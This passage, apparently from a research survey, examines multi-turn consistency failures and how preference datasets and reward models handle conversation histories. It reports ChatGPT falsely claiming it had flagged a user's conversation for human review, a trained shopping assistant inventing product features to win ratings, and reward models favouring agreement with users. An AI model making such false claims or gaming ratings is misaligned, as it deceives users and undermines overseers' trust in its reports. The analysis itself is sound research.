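Models also make the opposite mistake of keeping an answer after the user has corrected it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this contextual inertia. In some of their conversations, the facts arrive one at a time, as in Laban and colleagues' experiment. In others, the user gives a complete problem with wrong values and then corrects them. The researchers selected problems that the model usually solved when given everything in one message, and had GPT-4o diagnose the failed conversations. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to the model's earlier replies, and the rest to a new error in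 the last turn.

Chen and colleagues also compared each final reply with the one before it. The two were usually very similar, and just as similar when the earlier reply was misleading as when it was sound. The models therefore tended to reuse whatever they had written before, not their mistakes in particular.

GPT-4o's diagnoses of what caused a failure are weaker evidence than an intervention. In their five-model replication, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Some of these changes would probably happen on any second run, since the models' output varied somewhat even at temperature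 zero. Over all tasks, the average score rose by only 2.7 points.

The average effect was small, but it varied widely by task. Without their earlier replies, the models did 22.3 points better at issuing commands to other software but 13.3 points worse at programming, where an earlier draft often contains usable work. Shorter input does not explain the benefit. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers filled the gaps with enough repeated text to match the original length, and the improvement was almost the same (6.8 points instead of 6.9). In another test, on 237 conversations that had gone badly, they blanked one reply at a time. At least one removal improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, but most removals changed nothing. A reply's age hardly mattered, so deleting the oldest replies would not be a reliable fix.

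To study a similar question in real chats, Huang and colleagues had four models answer the same user messages with more or less of the history, and GPT-5 chose the better answer. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. Keeping only the last exchange often worked as well as keeping everything, but deleting the whole history made the answers much worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead." When the model could see its old code, it copied a distance setting from UMAP into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. Without the old code, it wrote a correct version.

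These results are weaker evidence about consistency, because GPT-5 judged only whether each answer dealt well with the current message and stayed on topic. If the assistant's old replies were removed from the runner's conversation, the model would no longer have its advice to run at most three days a week. It could then write an attractive timetable that contradicts this advice, and a judge using those two criteria might well prefer it. A one-sentence summary would help only if it included the three-day limit.

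Chen and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors as a remedy. They collect conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the complete request in one message, and train it on the final reply. A reply earns one reward for being correct and another for resembling what the model would have written in the single-message case. To calculate the second reward, they give the complete request to the original model and compute the probability it assigns to each token of the reply. The reward is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it would be √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A reply that carries over an abandoned assumption should score low on this second reward, because nothing in the complete request makes that assumption likely.

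Chen and colleagues report that this method worked better than standard fine-tuning, and that training on mathematics also helped with code. But the method may discourage honest corrections. A sentence such as "I said three hours earlier, but that ignored the melting" is very unlikely as an answer to a complete request, because there is no earlier answer to correct. The second reward therefore favours silently switching to five hours over acknowledging the change.

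### A million-word conversation

The experiments last 76 turns at most, but some real conversations are far longer. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks, who talked with ChatGPT for nearly a month in 2025. The transcripts contain more than a million words. ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

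When Brooks realized that none of this was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review. When he doubted this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked about the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that multiple critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether the company's systems have flagged a conversation.

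In this last exchange, ChatGPT made false claims and did not withdraw them when Brooks questioned it. A detector looking only for contradictions would miss this failure, because ChatGPT was consistent, repeating its original claim and adding details that fitted it. The exchange was also locally coherent, since each reply answered the question Brooks had asked.

One case can't show how common such conversations are, or whether length was the cause. ChatGPT might have made the same promise about a report in the first turn of a new chat. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same question with and without the long history, as in the experiments with split requests.

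### Forgetting, lack of skill or inconsistency?

A wrong reply late in a conversation may mean that the model failed to use something said earlier, or that it could not have done the task under any conditions. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by giving the model the same task both in one message and spread across several. The studies by Laban, Li and Chen and their colleagues make this comparison, which is their main strength. Studies of natural conversations usually lack it. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But a patient's second question differs from the first and may be harder.

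Even in the conversations behind Hy-MultiTurn, many failures had little to do with length. Ye and colleagues checked 1,875 conversations already flagged as suspect and found a substantial problem in 1,354. Fewer than half of these (643) fit one of their six categories. The rest mainly involved invented facts, tool or text-generation failures, gaps in specialist knowledge, and safety or refusal problems. The causes can also be hard to separate. In one of the pet-safety tasks, Grok 4.5's answer took the cat into account and avoided lilies, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats.

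Forgetting is harder to rule out than lack of skill. Laban and colleagues tried ending the split conversations with a message telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listing all the facts again and asking for another attempt. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same list was the first and only message. Simple forgetting can't explain the remaining 14 points, because the latest message contained every fact. The most obvious possible cause is the model's own earlier attempts, which were still in the history. The history was not unusually long, since all the tasks fitted within 20,000 tokens.

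In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that models have the ability they need but fail because of a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. This fits the premature answers well, since a model given only "How long before Jay's ready?" has to guess what kind of answer the user wants. It explains less about the restated requests, where GPT-4o still fell short even though the user's meaning was as clear as it would ever be.

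Better memory doesn't necessarily make users more satisfied. *MemUse* (2026) describes a four-month trial in which 40 people used a chatbot with seven different memory arrangements. The chatbot's accuracy on direct questions about past conversations ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, but users' satisfaction did not change. Forgetting may still be harmful, because people can be satisfied with a reply that conflicts with something they no longer remember.

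SEQUOR and Hy-MultiTurn come closest to measuring consistency, because they check replies against instructions and facts the user gave earlier. They do much less to test whether an assistant contradicts its own claims. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, a model that first answers "three hours" and later "five hours" without mentioning the change gets full marks.

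## What do preference datasets compare?

Preference training can correct these failures only if some of the training pairs reward a model for avoiding them. In four well-known public datasets, the two sides of a pair rarely differ before the last reply.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") from live conversations. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) presents a smaller dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, with several ratings for each reply. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the replies. A widely used version of it contains 61,135 pairs, according to *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K compiles pairs from other public datasets, including HelpSteer2.

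| Dataset | Pairs | Length of conversations | Where the sides diverge | Who judged | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 | Typically about four choices each | Last reply | Crowdworkers | More helpful and honest, or more harmful |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | One turn | The only reply | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | One turn in about 71% of cases | Last reply | At least three people per reply | Five ratings, including helpfulness and coherence |
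| Skywork 80K | About 80,000 | Mostly one turn | Last reply | Mostly models, some people | Varies by source |

### How one conversation becomes several records

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a language model about any text task they liked. At each turn, they chose between two replies and continued from the one they picked. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer the more helpful and honest reply but otherwise let them define helpfulness, so each worker could decide whether a contradiction with an earlier turn mattered. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which suggests that many did little checking. They may not have reread earlier turns for contradictions either, since that also takes effort.

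Lambert notes that the interface also allowed a general rating of the conversation. The reward model, however, learned only from the choices between replies.

PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, a page of software documentation, lists two columns for a processed version of the data, "chosen" and "rejected". Each contains a conversation. A simplified record based on the runner's conversation would look like this:

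| Part of the record | "chosen" | "rejected" |
|---|---|---|
| History | Three turns about running, then her request for a plan | The same text |
| Last reply | A timetable with three runs | A timetable with five runs |

Researchers usually write such a pair as a triplet of a prompt x, a winning reply and a losing reply, as in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025). Both replies respond to the same x, so this notation cannot represent two different histories.

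Since workers chose a reply each turn, the runner's conversation would produce four records. The first would contain her opening message and two possible answers. The second would contain that message, the chosen answer, her question about how many days to run, and two possible answers to that question. Lambert describes this splitting as common and warns that developers must do it carefully to avoid biasing the data. For instance, a forty-turn conversation could supply forty records, while a one-turn chat supplies one.

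The records don't link a worker's choices across turns. Suppose a worker picks "Three at most" in the second turn, then picks a timetable with five runs in the fourth because its layout is clearer. Both choices enter the dataset as examples of good behaviour, although together they reward the assistant for contradicting itself.

Another drawback of choosing at every turn is that the person asking the questions also judges the answers and may favour replies that agree with her. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether different people should do the two jobs. Splitting the jobs would make multi-turn conversations impractical, because the person writing the next message would have to wait for someone else to choose a reply.

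About 44,000 of the HH-RLHF comparisons come from red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. The workers picked the more harmful reply and continued from it, so these conversations tended to get worse, whereas the others in the dataset tended to improve. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to trick the models fully, but they recommend that others continue from the better reply. Continuing from the harmful reply can also make the better next reply inconsistent with the conversation so far. If the assistant has already begun helping to plan a bank robbery, for example, the better next reply is a refusal. Pairs like this can teach a model to stop helping with a harmful request, but the workers' criterion did not require the assistant to acknowledge the change.

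Anthropic's reward models predicted workers' choices slightly better in the first turn than in later ones, where their accuracy stayed nearly constant. The models may have used the longer conversation histories well, or the workers' choices may rarely have depended on earlier turns.

### Missing and altered histories

UltraFeedback's pairs have no earlier turns. Several models answer the same prompt, and GPT-4 rates the answers. Developers often pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. GPT-4 can penalize an answer for contradicting itself, but not for contradicting an earlier reply. Most of the Skywork pairs are similar, except that a reward model scored the answers. Fewer than a tenth of the Skywork pairs come from HelpSteer2.

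About 29% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 include earlier turns. Most of the user messages come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their chats with ChatGPT. The NVIDIA team removed ChatGPT's replies to avoid licensing problems and had one of its own models write new ones, so users' follow-up messages respond to answers that are no longer there. If a user wrote "I'll take the second plan" and the new answer offers only one plan, the conversation is already incoherent before it reaches the replies that people rated.

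The raters scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five properties, including coherence. The team had to clarify whether raters should consider previous turns when scoring coherence. Raters initially agreed least on this property, with a kappa of 0.17. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team clarified the instructions and filtered the ratings, kappa reached 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness.

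The average coherence score was 3.64, and Wang and colleagues concluded that producing coherent responses is "no longer a challenge for the stronger models". That may be true of single replies, but Laban and colleagues found that strong models still did much worse when a request came in pieces. The high average may explain part of the low agreement, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the scores are the same.

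### Judging mainly by the last turn

Instructions can direct a rater to the end of a conversation even when the rater has all of it. For *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 13,356 pairs of spoken dialogues, each with two to 16 turns. The two dialogues in a pair differ throughout, so the pairs compare whole conversations. For most of the pairs, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro listen to both versions and then removed those of poor quality. Their prompt included the sentence "We are especially interested in the quality of the FINAL TURN".

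Gemini scored the final turn of each dialogue on content, naturalness and coherence, where coherence meant how well that turn used what came before. A dialogue needed at least 3 out of 5 for content and coherence to stay in the dataset. An eight-turn dialogue could therefore pass even if a speaker contradicted herself between the second and fourth turns.

These scores served only as a filter, and the researchers decided which side would win when they made the pairs. In most pairs, the winner is a recording of real people and the loser is a synthetic version of the same words. In another 2,500, the winner is a casual rewrite of a dialogue and the loser is the more formal original. The rewriting models had to preserve the meaning of every utterance, so both sides make essentially the same claims, and a contradiction in one should also appear in the other. A reward model can learn from these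 pairs what a natural conversation sounds like, but they contain almost no information about consistency.

Reward models may not even need the whole last reply to predict a label. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut off the ends of the replies in preference datasets, including Skywork's, and trained reward models on what was left. Models trained on the first half or less of each reply did about as well as models trained on full replies, and sometimes better. This fits a known problem that Lambert calls prefix bias, in which the beginning of a reply influences the preference too much.

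A less worrying explanation of the result is that replies that begin well usually continue well, so the opening may be a good guide to the rest. But a reward model trained on such pairs gets little training signal for detecting faults that appear late. The runner's timetable breaks the promise of rest days as soon as it lists a run on Tuesday after one on Monday. If it instead listed runs on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, the fault would appear only in the last line, where the fourth run exceeds the agreed limit.

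The experiment shortened the replies but not the histories, so it does not show that labels are independent of the earlier conversation. To test that, researchers could leave the last replies intact and either remove the histories or swap them between records. If a reward model trained on the altered data predicted the original labels as well as one trained on the unaltered data, the labels would contain little information about how replies fit the earlier conversation.

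Reward models can also learn to favour features that merely tend to accompany winning replies, such as length, tone and agreement with the user. Ye, Zheng and Zhang call these shortcuts. A reward model that favours agreement would give a high score to an assistant that abandons good advice when the runner asks "Are you sure?"

### Datasets that use more of the conversation

To build WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues used users' later messages to judge earlier replies. They took 148,715 multi-turn conversations between users and ChatGPT from WildChat and had GPT-4 look for messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as "thank you" or "revise it". About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one such message. When a user complained about a reply, it became the rejected reply in a pair. GPT-4 then summarized what the user wanted and wrote a better reply as the preferred one.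 The dataset has 20,281 pairs. Its prompts, including the conversation history, average 929 tokens, about five times the average in HH-RLHF.

The later message adds information that a rater could not get from the two replies alone. In a check of 500 pairs, GPT-4 reliably favoured the intended winner only when it also saw the summary of the user's wishes. But the two replies still share one history, and a failure enters the dataset only if the user complains and GPT-4 recognizes the complaint. GPT-4 agreed moderately with human experts on user dissatisfaction (kappa = 0.50). If the runner never noticed that her timetable contradicted the earlier advice, she would not complain, and the timetable would not become a losing reply.

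*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants scored replies from up to four models to their opening message and continued with the model they scored highest. In each later turn, they scored two replies from that model, so they were again comparing replies to the same history. They also wrote comments on the whole conversation but had no second version to compare it with.

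*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what long conversations require, because people compared both individual turns and whole conversations. Language models played both user and assistant in conversations that mix text and images. Each opening question grows into a tree. In every round, models propose about ten follow-up questions, of which one to three are usually kept. They then propose at least ten answers to each of those questions, of which two to four are usually kept. If two questions with three answers each are kept, every branch splits into six, so three rounds produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible conversations. Two branches can share a beginning and then diverge several turns before the end.

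After pruning, 52,600 conversations remained, and about 42% of them had five or more turns. Thirty full-time annotators scored individual turns and chose the better one, then did the same for whole conversations. The dataset contains 32,459 sets of these annotations. One of the five scores for a whole conversation is context awareness. An assistant gets 0 if it ignores or contradicts the history and 3 if it understands the context fully and never contradicts it.

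The annotations offer some evidence that good turns don't guarantee a good conversation. Chen, Hong and colleagues report that replies could score well individually while the conversation drifted in style or left out steps essential to the user's task. But models trained to predict the annotators' preferences did better when they learned from single turns than when they learned directly from whole conversations. So having people compare whole conversations does not by itself ensure that a reward model learns what makes one conversation better than another.

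InterMT is also a limited source of data on consistency. Four of its nine scores concern images, and the annotators based their overall preferences on the combined scores. A conversation with a contradiction could therefore win because its images were better. Models had filtered the conversations for consistency with earlier turns before the annotators saw them, which probably removed many of the contradictions a reward model would need to learn from.

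### What companies don't publish

Leading chatbot companies also train on private preference data and disclose little about it. Wang and colleagues note that Meta reported using over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2, and 10 million data samples for Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling. These totals don't show how often the two conversations being compared differed before the last reply, or whether raters had to check for contradictions.

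According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Standard contracts with data suppliers often forbid publication, and even a fairly small contract can cost around $500,000, so outside researchers can't easily collect comparable data. Companies can also collect preferences from users, for example by showing them two replies or asking for a thumbs up or down, but it is usually unclear whether they use these responses for training or only to compare models. The public datasets therefore don't show whether leading companies already train on comparisons of whole conversations.

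## Why do comparisons of final replies leave conversation quality undetermined?

Even an unlimited supply of perfect comparisons between final replies would leave part of a reward model's score undetermined. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so any part common to both scores cancels out.

### The part that cancels

Let h be the history, y1 and y2 two possible replies, and R(h, y) the score that a reward model gives to reply y after history h. Now take any function f that assigns a number to each history, and add it to the scores to make a second reward model, R′(h, y) = R(h, y) + f(h). The difference between its scores is

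R′(h, y1) − R′(h, y2) = R(h, y1) + f(h) − R(h, y2) − f(h) = R(h, y1) − R(h, y2)

Both reward models therefore give every pair the same probability, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because f(h) cancels in those too. f(h) could be a measure of how well the conversation has gone so far or a count of its commas.

Suppose the runner accepts her timetable and, in a fifth turn, asks for some stretches. The timetable has three runs in one version of the conversation and five in the other, so the second version's history contains a contradiction. In each version, a rater compares a clear stretching routine with a vague one.

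| Timetable in the history | Last reply | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs | Clear routine | 4 | 4 |
| Three runs | Vague routine | 2 | 2 |
| Five runs | Clear routine | 4 | −1 |
| Five runs | Vague routine | 2 | −3 |

Model B subtracts 5 points for the contradiction in the history, and model A subtracts nothing. But both score the clear routine 2 points above the vague one, so both give it an 88% chance of winning and fit the raters' choices equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute measure. If the new pairs also compare final replies, models A and B will have identical accuracy and calibration, and only their effects in use can differ.

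Raters may even have penalized the contradiction when it first appeared. The timetable was the last reply in the fourth turn, so a comparison of two timetables could have trained both models to score three runs higher. One turn later, the timetable is part of the history, and the comparisons of stretching routines don't require a reward model to keep that penalty.

Preference data compare replies to the same conversation history, so they don't determine how replies to different histories compare. The same problem arises when rating players in two chess clubs that never play each other. The games show who is strongest within each club, but adding 200 points to everyone in one club would fit the results just as well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training can recover the true preference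 probabilities if the formula suits the data, but the guarantee covers only pairs that the data compare.

Developers can settle the ambiguity by convention. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the median, which would be meaningless if each model had its own offset. They added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which pushes the two scores towards being equal and opposite. In the example, the clear routine would get about 1 and the vague one about −1 whichever timetable came before, so the buried contradiction would not lower either score. DPO also has a built-in convention. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under its implicit reward, the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's replies equals 1 for every history, where β controls how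 far the new model may move from the reference. A spoiled conversation and a good one therefore start from the same baseline. Both conventions make the scores well defined, but neither adds information about which history is better.

A real reward model also has less freedom than the algebra suggests, because it scores every history with the same network weights. If it learns to mark down a last reply that contradicts an earlier one, it may keep marking down the contradiction after the conversation has moved on, but the comparisons don't guarantee this. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out dialogue comparisons, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 candidate replies more than half the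 time. They disagreed this often about replies to the same prompt, which the data at least constrain, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement about histories.

### When it matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when several reward functions fit the same data, the ambiguity is a problem only if they lead to different results in the intended use.

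For choosing among replies to one fixed history, they don't. Best-of-N selection picks the same reply under models A and B, since adding 5 points to every candidate leaves the order unchanged. The same holds for reinforcement learning on single replies. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by f(h) have the same optimal policy, even with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. That policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

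(reference probability of y) × exp(R(h, y)/β)

Adding f(h) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every reply, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This helps explain why ordinary preference data remain useful in conversations. In the *MUSIC* experiments, Li and colleagues used a reward model trained on ordinary Skywork pairs to pick the best reply in each of three turns. Their model judge clearly preferred the resulting conversations to ones written without selection.

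The ambiguity does matter when someone uses the scores to compare whole conversations, such as when deciding which of two transcripts to train on. Model A gives equal scores to the two transcripts that end with the clear stretching routine, while model B scores the consistent one 5 points higher. A third model that added 5 points for the contradiction would score the inconsistent one higher and fit the data equally well.

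The difference between models A and B also matters when the policy's own earlier replies create the history. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximize the sum of its scores over the last two turns. The three-run timetable scores 3, and the five-run timetable scores 3.5 because of its layout. The assistant then gives the clear routine. Model A scores the routine 4 after either timetable, so the consistent conversation totals 3 + 4 = 7, the inconsistent one totals 3.5 + 4 = 7.5, and the assistant learns to contradict itself. Model B scores the routine 4 after the three-run timetable but −1 after the five-run timetable, so the totals are 7 and 2.5, and the assistant learns to stay consistent. InstructGPT-style training avoids this problem only because each episode ends after one reply.

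Even a constant shift in reply scores can change an assistant's behaviour when conversations vary in length. For example, an assistant might give a complete plan in one reply that scores 2, or spread it over four replies that score 1 each. The longer conversation has the higher total, 4 against 2. If every score were 2 points lower, no comparison between replies would change, but the shorter conversation would have the higher total, 0 against −4. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found the same effect in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves from square to square. An arbitrary offset in the learned scores could bias the agent towards ending its task or avoiding the end.

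Comparing different histories would remove the harmful part of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between complete sequences of behaviour determine the reward except for parts that can't affect the best policy. Mainly the timing of the reward remains undetermined. A reward model could penalize the contradiction in the fourth turn or the fifth, as long as the differences between the total rewards of complete conversations stay the same. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In practice, two conversations in a comparison would probably share an opening message, so the totals for each opening could shift by an arbitrary constant. This shift is harmless because the user writes the opening message. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) builds its training method on comparisons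 between complete conversations.

Another option is to compare replies to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this can improve annotation, because such replies tend to differ more in quality and are easier to rank. It would also link groups of replies that are otherwise never compared with each other. But a rater who compares a marathon plan with a reply about shoes may favour the reply to the easier request, so the label would reflect the user's question as well as the assistant's work.

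### What final replies can still teach about consistency

Final-reply comparisons can still reveal when a reply contradicts the history. Subtracting one candidate's score from the other's cancels only the part that depends on the history alone. Whether the timetable contradicts the second turn depends on both the history and the timetable. If one candidate has three runs and the other five, the penalty applies only to the one that contradicts the second turn, so it remains in the score difference.

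The size of the learned penalty depends on how many raters notice the contradiction. Suppose those who notice always choose the three-run timetable, while the others choose the five-run one 73% of the time because it looks better. If 30% notice, the three-run timetable wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.27, or about 49%, of the comparisons, and a reward model learns to score the two almost equally. If 60% notice, it wins about 71%, and the model learns to score it roughly 0.9 points higher. A small penalty can therefore mean that raters care little about contradictions or that they often miss them.

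The two candidates must also differ in consistency, but they often don't, because both usually come from the same model or similar ones. If a model contradicts its earlier advice 90% of the time in some situation, and the two candidates are independent, both will contain the contradiction in 81% of pairs, and only 18% of pairs will contrast a consistent reply with an inconsistent one. Faults that a model commits almost every time are therefore the hardest to correct through comparisons, unless someone deliberately adds a better reply.

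Existing reward models seem weak at checking replies against a long history. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that current reward models focus on qualities of the reply itself, such as safety and helpfulness, and that even strong ones became unreliable when they had to account for a long context. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge the management of long-term memory, reports that accuracy fell as sequences grew longer. Several of the models also gave inconsistent verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. These results don't show whether the cause is the training pairs or a general difficulty with long inputs.

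### One label and borrowed histories

A preference label doesn't show why a reply won, so a reward model can learn shortcuts such as favouring a certain length over consistency. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models separately on six kinds of preference and found that the models often struggled to capture several at once. Developers can close this gap, unlike the one left by the free function f(h), without changing the form of the data. They could collect pairs in which the consistent reply is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, or ask raters to score consistency separately.

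The conversation histories are another weakness because many come from an older model or another company's model, whose mistakes may not resemble those of the policy in training. A reward model might learn to recognize an older chatbot's blunt contradictions and then have to score a policy that hedges its advice a little more in each turn. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve this problem when the preference data came from a different source, as they generally do. In their summarization experiments, reward models trained on the same data ranked outputs less consistently with one another as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

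### Raters can't see what happens next

A rater judges the final reply without seeing how the conversation continues, although much of the reply's value may lie in how it helps later turns. For example, if a user asks who won the football championship, the assistant can guess which kind of football the user means or ask a clarifying question. Asking looks like a delay to a rater who sees only the two replies, because the guess already looks like a complete answer.

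Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this discourages models from asking. They had a language model play users who meant different things by the same question, let each user answer the clarifying question, and labelled the replies by whether the final answer was the one the user wanted. Models trained on these labels did 4–5% better at giving each user the right answer than models trained on standard preferences, and they learned to answer directly when no clarification was necessary. The pairs still consisted of two replies to the same history, so changing the labels alone was enough to change what the models learned. The experiment simulated only one exchange ahead, on short factual questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle advice whose effects take twenty turns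 to appear.

People comparing two replies may see no difference between them even when one would lead to a better conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulated many continuations of conversations about emotional support and charitable donations, and labeled as better the replies that more often led to the desired ending, such as a donation. Two annotators then judged 160 pairs of replies for each task without seeing the continuations. Agreement among the two annotators and the simulated label was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for donations. When the annotators disagreed with the simulated label, they often called the pair a tie. The researchers suggest that people could not anticipate how the conversation would develop. It is equally plausible that some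 of these replies were equally good, and that the difference in simulated outcomes came from chance or from quirks of the simulated user. Continuing the conversations with real users could distinguish between these explanations.

Poor foresight does more harm when a model can exploit it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. A language model played the customers and rated each interaction before it was shown whether the purchase met the customer's needs. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while the true value of the purchases fell, eventually below that of buying nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed two televisions had 8K resolution, although neither did. When the researchers showed the simulated customers a likely outcome before asking for a rating, the purchases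 improved and the assistant admitted that no television met the requirement.

The customers in that experiment had no way to check the assistant's claims, so the danger is probably smaller than the result suggests when raters can consult the facts. In the runner's case, a rater can check the timetable against the earlier advice, because both are in the transcript, but can't check what five runs a week will do to her knee.

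### Could judgements of single turns be added up?

If raters had perfect foresight, however, they would choose at every turn the reply most likely to make the whole conversation go well. Adding up their judgements of single turns would then measure the quality of the whole conversation, and nobody would need to compare two transcripts.

The argument uses three quantities from reinforcement learning. The value V(h) is the total reward still obtainable from history h if the assistant continues as well as possible. Q(h, y) is the total if it first gives reply y and then continues as well as possible. The advantage is the difference between them:

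A(h, y) = Q(h, y) − V(h)

The best reply in any history has an advantage of 0, and every worse reply has a negative advantage. Knox and colleagues contrast two theories of how people compare pieces of behaviour. In the standard theory, people add up the rewards within each piece. In the alternative, they judge how far each piece falls short of the best possible decisions, which is the same as adding up the advantages. In one illustration, two agents each take two steps and lose a point per step, but one moves towards its goal and the other moves away. Their rewards are equal, but most people would prefer the first agent, as the alternative theory predicts. The same group had earlier found that this theory also fitted a set of human choices better than the standard one.

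If raters do judge advantages, the missing f(h) is no longer arbitrary. It has to be whatever number makes the best reply in each history score exactly 0. The sum over turns then has a simple meaning. If the consequences of each reply are predictable and r(t) is the reward earned in turn t, then

A(h(t), y(t)) = r(t) + V(h(t+1)) − V(h(t))

In the sum of these terms, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum therefore equals the conversation's total reward minus V(h(1)), the best total available at the start. Two conversations with the same opening message share that starting value, so the sums rank them correctly.

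| Reply | Consistent conversation | Contradiction, then correction | Contradiction left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Next reply | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | −5 | −7 |

On this reading, model A correctly took no points off the stretching routine for a contradiction in the history, because the timetable had already lost 5 points when the contradiction appeared. It would be a mistake to treat the last reply's score as a score for the whole conversation. The earlier objection to averaging isolated scores doesn't apply here either, since each advantage depends on the full history.

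Knox and colleagues use this idea to explain the success of ordinary chatbot training. Developers usually train on each turn as if later turns didn't matter, which is hard to justify if the scores are rewards. But if the scores are advantages, picking the highest-scoring reply in each turn is the best strategy for the entire conversation. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove a related result with a weaker requirement. Suppose that in every history, the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected long-run value as the old policy's, assuming the old policy continues the conversation afterward. Then the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. They estimate these long-run values from the outcomes of recorded conversations, so their method doesn't depend on a rater's foresight.

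The counterargument shows that single-turn training can improve a whole conversation. It doesn't show that ordinary final-reply labels will do so, because several of its assumptions fail in practice. The first is that raters can foresee where an interaction is heading. This holds for an agent on a grid, where people can see at a glance which way it should go, but not for a conversation. The experiments on clarifying questions and shopping advice suggest that this lack of foresight changes what models learn.

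Knox and colleagues' account also defines advantages under the assumption that the assistant will continue perfectly. A perfect assistant would correct the timetable in the next turn, so a rater who expected this might barely penalize the contradiction. Real models often build on their early mistakes, as Laban and colleagues found. The relevant continuation is the current model's, which changes whenever training changes the model. Jiang and colleagues therefore collect new conversations after each round of training. They warn that their estimates are reliable only for the kinds of replies the model tried.

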